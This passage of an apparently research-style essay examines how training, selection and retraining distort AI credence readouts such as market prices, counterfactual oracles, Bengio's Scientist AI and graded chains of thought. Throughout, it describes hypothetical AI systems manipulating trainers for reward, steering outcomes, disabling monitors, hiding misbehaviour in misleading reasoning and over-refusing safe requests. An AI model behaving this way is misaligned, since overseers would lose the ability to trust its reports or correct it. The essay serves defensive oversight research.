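The limit also disappears if developers make variants of the winner and choose again. Ten rounds of choosing among 100 variants could multiply the chance of an inherited flaw by 100 in each round, which makes repeated selection a slow kind of training. Much ordinary development works like this. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes it as "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again. If they keep adjusting the setup until an alarming credence falls,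 they put pressure on that credence even though no loss function includes it.

### Settling more sentences

When an AI's credences are market prices, overseers who doubt a price can find out whether the sentence is true and give the market the answer, instead of penalizing the price. This also puts pressure on the price, but only towards the truth, so the price may rise or fall. If the price of "this plan disables its monitors" is too high, tests in a sealed environment will lower it, and no trader has to lose money to keep it low.

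However, developers can bias prices even with true evidence if they choose what to test. Suppose two equally common kinds of plan each have a 30% risk of being dangerous, but the market prices the first kind at 0.40 and the second at 0.20. If developers test only the first kind because its price is worrying, they will find that 30% of those plans are dangerous, and the price will fall to 0.30. The price of the second kind will stay at 0.20, so the average price will fall from 0.30, which was correct, to 0.25. Overseers can avoid this by choosing at random which plans to test, including plans that look safe.

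The main objection to this approach is that it takes many tests when dangers are rare. A hundred random tests are enough to estimate a 30% risk to within about 9 percentage points. But overseers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 disables its monitors. They also learn little from the tests about plans that behave differently outside the sealed environment.

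### When an added trader is a penalty

Trainers can also put what they know into the market directly. Under "complete feedback", which Abram Demski proposed in 2024, they can insert any trader they like. Demski contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where trainers supply only rewards. An agent trained that way may adopt the hypothesis that whatever people will reward is good, which gives it a reason to manipulate them. No pattern of rewards can rule out this hypothesis, but in a market a trainer can insert a trader that bets against it.

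A system of this kind also responds to feedback it expects. If it predicts that a trainer will soon say that staying still is best, it stays still at once. Trainers who don't want this can word the feedback so that it applies only from the moment they give it. Demski adds that the system should learn to distrust feedback it could get only by manipulating people. A trader with enough money might still buy a pattern of sentences that leads the trainers to reinforce that pattern, and the trainers would have to notice this and bet against it. Demski therefore considers complete feedback necessary for safety but not sufficient.

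Developers who can add any trader to the market can also add a subsidised seller, which was a price penalty in another form. They can tell from a trader's account whether it is making the prices more accurate or acting as a penalty. Suppose they add a trader that sells an alarming sentence at 20 cents. If such sentences are true 10% of the time, the trader gains 10 cents a share on average and has made the prices more accurate. If they are true 30% of the time, it loses 10 cents a share on average and becomes a penalty if the developers keep refilling its account so that it can continue. Developers can avoid this by funding the trader only once, which lets the rest of the market overrule it.

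The same test applies to a trader that cancels another trader, because the first loses exactly what the second gains. The trainers lose $100 if they cancel an informed trader that would have earned $100 buying alarming sentences, but they make money if they cancel a trader that was wrong. They learn nothing from the test about sentences that never settle, because bets on them never pay out.

An added trader can be useful without betting against the facts. For example, the forecast of retraining described earlier would come true at a price near 0 or near 1, and a trader could tip the market towards either. In the discussion of Demski's proposal, one commenter had no complaint about feedback that only chooses between such outcomes, but objected to giving a system false beliefs about, say, bioweapons. A trader that tips the market still decides what will happen, so people should know it is there.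 Demski wants such systems to be as open as possible with users about cases with several self-fulfilling answers, and to leave the important decisions to people.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

People act on market prices, and their actions change the outcomes that later settle the market. Adding evidence and traders doesn't remove this problem. An older family of proposals removes it by scoring a predictor only on answers that nobody has read.

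*True answers from AI* describes an AI in a sealed box that can send out a single number, q. Before anyone reads the number, a random process erases it with some small probability, and the AI earns a reward only if it is erased. Suppose people want to ask about an alarming sentence, and let u be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. If the number is erased, the AI earns 2qu − q². If its credence in the sentence is c, its expected reward in that case is 2qc − q², which is highest at q = c. If people read the number, the AI earns nothing whatever they do, so it has no reason to mislead them.

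This kind of forecaster doesn't lose reward when its warning prevents the event it predicted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people should want this from an AI that identifies future risks. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the idea as two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the first.

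This protects only against the AI influencing the event through its answer. When the AI gives the best answer, its expected reward is c², where c is its credence. That is 0.09 for a credence of 0.30 and 0.81 for a credence of 0.90, so an AI that could affect the event in another way would gain by making the monitors more likely to fail. The familiar score −(q − u)² leads to the same honest answer but rewards making the event more predictable in either direction. Both scores need the sealed box because neither gives the AI a reason to leave the event alone.

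Something also has to check what happened in the hidden cases. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assigns this to an automated checker and assumes that the AI can't manipulate it. Plans in the hidden cases must also run without a warning, so overseers who hide 1% of prices face the same problem as the decision markets that deployed 1% of rejected plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by placing the erasures only in the AI's model of the world. No real plan then runs unwatched, but the accuracy of the answers depends on the accuracy of that model.

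A commenter on *True answers from AI* described the proposal as hiding a learner's output whenever developers gather training data. The commenter noted that this reveals a learner's beliefs only if the learner was trained on this score, and was more interested in whether developers could train a learner for some other task and have it reveal useful information about its internal state. An example would be an agent that chooses actions to achieve a goal and honestly reports how well it expects to do. In a market with a separate acting policy, hiding the answers could make the prices honest, but the method doesn't make the policy use those prices.

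### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the predictor's live results from its training. The paper's design, Scientist AI, contains a predictor that gives a probability for any statement in ordinary language, so people could read its credences much as they would read a market's prices. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a broad set of starting assumptions with those data. The training loss is zero only if the match is exact.

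The data distinguish facts from claims that people have made. A verified measurement is recorded as a fact. A claim on a flat-earth website is recorded as something the website published in a certain year, and the predictor is trained to estimate whether the claim is true. Overseers who ask "will this plan disable its monitors?" in the form used for facts should therefore get the predictor's own estimate rather than a guess at what people would say. This is meant to avoid the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described, but Bengio and colleagues say it only partly solves the problem, because a network might have beliefs that it can't put into words.

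The central requirement is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own forecasts. Bengio's talk on the same research, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that training must rule out both actual and anticipated interaction with the world. Otherwise, a predictor might give biased answers that lead engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors.

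An example from the paper shows what the formal version of this requirement excludes. A point on a line moves one step up or down each turn, and the chance of an upward step depends on the published forecast. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance becomes equal to it, so a predictor could steer the point while remaining perfectly accurate. Consequence-invariance requires the forecasts to be symmetric around zero, so a predictor that gives an upward step a probability of 60% at −3 must give it 40% at +3. The predictor therefore can't push the point towards +5 from every starting position, because that would require forecasts above 50% at both −3 and +3.

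However, a predictor that always steers the point back to 0 passes this test, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. "The monitors work" and "the monitors fail" are not obviously mirror images, so it is hard to say how much the formal requirement would protect an alarming sentence.

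### The safety argument and its assumptions

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding the answer. If release would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an agreed limit.

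Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces such a predictor. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. At every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

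The proof takes a few lines, because the overall chance is an average over the bands and the chance in each band is at most C × R. Almost all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Red teams could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

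Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

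The argument depends heavily on that independence, because a network can make 10,000 errors for a single reason. If one predictor in 100 has a quirk that lowers all its estimates of harm, at least 1% of predictors will make every error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity of such predictors "can collapse" if harmful errors line up with changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss. A price penalty would push directly towards such a quirk, so their argument is another reason to avoid one.

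They argue that C is small because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training would concentrate on them only if danger happened to be linked to something training does respond to, such as accuracy or consistency. This seems plausible if developers follow the rules, but the argument relies on there being no known cause, and nobody has measured C for a real training process.

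The conclusion also requires that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the same guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below the guardrail's limit, and the increases add up. After 1,000 answers, the probability of disaster would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues state the honest predictor's safety as a separate assumption, which developers would have to check for each harm and each deployment.

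The argument doesn't cover some risks, including mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, and data chosen to mislead. The paper also sets out requirements for a system but doesn't include an implementation. When asked which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio said that the statements the predictor uses to explain its data could drift from their ordinary meanings. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but said he couldn't completely rule it out. If it did happen, overseers could still read the predictor's credence in each sentence, but they couldn't be sure what the sentence meant.

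Demski raises a different concern, that a predictor built only for accuracy, without regard for its effects, could unintentionally make harmful self-fulfilling forecasts once people trust it. In Scientist AI, the code around the predictor addresses this by looking for a forecast that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, the code chooses among them by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. The choice of outcome is then visible in ordinary code, which fits Demski's request for openness, although someone still has to write good rules.

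### Retraining after a worrying answer

The argument covers only a single training run on fixed data. Developers who get a worrying answer may well retrain the predictor, and whether that restores the incentive depends on what they change.

Developers can safely add evidence. Bengio and colleagues allow observed deployment results to be included as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. If a predictor gives a 40% chance that a plan disables its monitors, developers can test similar plans, record the results and train a new predictor, whose estimate may be higher or lower.

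Suppose the developers instead change the random seed until a run gives a lower estimate, and keep that run. This breaks the paper's rule that developers may choose between versions of the predictor only by measures computed from the fixed data. It also favours predictors that underestimate harm, which are the ones the theorem is meant to exclude. With 100 independent runs, the bound grows by at most a factor of 100, so a bound of one in a billion would still be at most one in ten million. If the developers fine-tune the worrying predictor until its estimate falls, there is no such limit, and the argument that C is small no longer applies.

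Quirks that survive one round of selection disappear if the next run starts from random weights, but they can accumulate over the years if each run continues from the last selected predictor. In that case, a company could follow the rules within every run and still end up with predictors whose credences reassure it.

Even honest retraining can bias the data. If overseers stop every plan with a high estimate of harm, the next dataset will contain outcomes only for plans that the previous predictor rated as safe. This doesn't bring back the incentive to manipulate, because each predictor trains on a fixed dataset and gains nothing from biasing the next one. But the new predictor can't learn which of the stopped plans would have been harmless, so overseers again need random tests.

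Hidden-answer training and Scientist AI both make the training score independent of how people respond to an answer, but they can't stop developers from discarding a system whose answers they don't like. A system kept because of answers people read has been under selection pressure, whatever its training score. Hidden-answer training learns from new events, as long as nobody has read the forecasts about them, while Scientist AI learns from records that were complete before the run began.

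A market that settles bets after people have read its prices fails the Scientist AI standard, because its traders earn money from outcomes that the prices helped to bring about. Developers could meet the standard more closely by settling only bets about past events that the traders haven't yet seen, such as those recorded in old sensor logs, or about plans whose prices nobody read. But the traders would then get less evidence, and wrong prices would last longer. Nobody has worked out the best balance between reducing the incentive to influence events and correcting prices quickly.

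### Reading without grading

AI companies already face a version of this choice with a language model's chain of thought. Reading it for signs of misbehaviour but keeping it out of the reward applies the least direct pressure. OpenAI monitors internal coding agents and long-running sessions. It says it focused especially on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

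OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write misleading reasoning. The post also reports that OpenAI accidentally broke this policy in some training runs by giving graders, which are language models that read a transcript and score it, access to the chain of thought. OpenAI kept the policy and said it was working on better internal processes to prevent this from happening again.

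Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis that the grading had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. That is reassuring about these runs, but it doesn't show that grading is harmless in general, since a grader that can see the reasoning may or may not base its score on it. The accident also shows that a policy of not grading needs technical enforcement. In a market-based system, developers could keep the prices on a separate server that the training code can't query, instead of relying on everyone to leave them out of the reward.

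A readout is still under some pressure even when it isn't part of the reward. When monitors detect that a model has cheated, developers usually fix the task or the reward and train again. The new model may not cheat, or it may cheat without being detected, and the developers will stop looking in either case. This pressure is far weaker than a penalty's because it acts once per investigation rather than at every training step.

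### The case for training on readouts anyway

Goodfire, which employs several of the researchers who measured how probes decay under training, argues that avoiding such training gives up too much. According to Goodfire, developers choose the data and the reward but have little control over what a model learns from them. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic problems written in pirate speech gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Researchers could break each training update into labelled parts, then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech. Goodfire eventually wants a language model to make this choice for every example, guided by a written set of principles.

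Goodfire accepts that deleting the pirate component from each update fails, because the data still reward it and the model finds another way to represent it. The same happens when researchers train a model directly against a probe. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", which means changing what training rewards rather than blocking what the model learns from it. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire took the reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model. It reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

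The experiments by Fel and colleagues support part of this claim, since the original probe stayed almost as accurate when the reward came from a frozen model. But the trained models also refused more safe requests, so a readout can stay accurate while training on it makes behaviour worse in another way. These results also come from Goodfire's own researchers, and hallucinations are a fairly easy target, since a model can avoid them by admitting that it doesn't know. A harder test would be a case where a dangerous plan earns more reward than a safe one.

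In a market-based system, the equivalent would be to freeze a copy of the market, use its prices to reward the component that writes plans, and leave the live market untouched. The gradient couldn't corrupt the frozen prices, but traders couldn't correct them either. If the planner started writing plans with dangers that the frozen market underpriced, the live market's prices might come to reflect those dangers as sentences settled. Developers could treat a growing gap between the two sets of prices as a warning to stop.

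Goodfire also responds to the objection that a readout used in training can no longer serve as an independent check. It suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, but developers can use slower methods for testing because they need to test a model thoroughly only once before deployment. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and notes that tools based on the same assumptions about how networks store information may miss the same things.

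A second tool helps less the more its errors overlap with the first tool's. Suppose each of two tools misses 10% of dangerous plans, and training continues until every remaining dangerous plan evades the first. The second still catches 90% of these plans if the tools' errors are independent, but none if both tools miss the same plans. Two markets that learn from the same sensor log could easily miss the same plans, because both would miss a plan that falsifies the log.

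The second tool also stops being independent if developers keep retraining until a system passes. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, and each retrained version is just as dangerous as the last. After n attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds one half by the seventh attempt. To keep the test useful, developers have to limit the number of attempts in advance or find out why a system failed before they train the next one.
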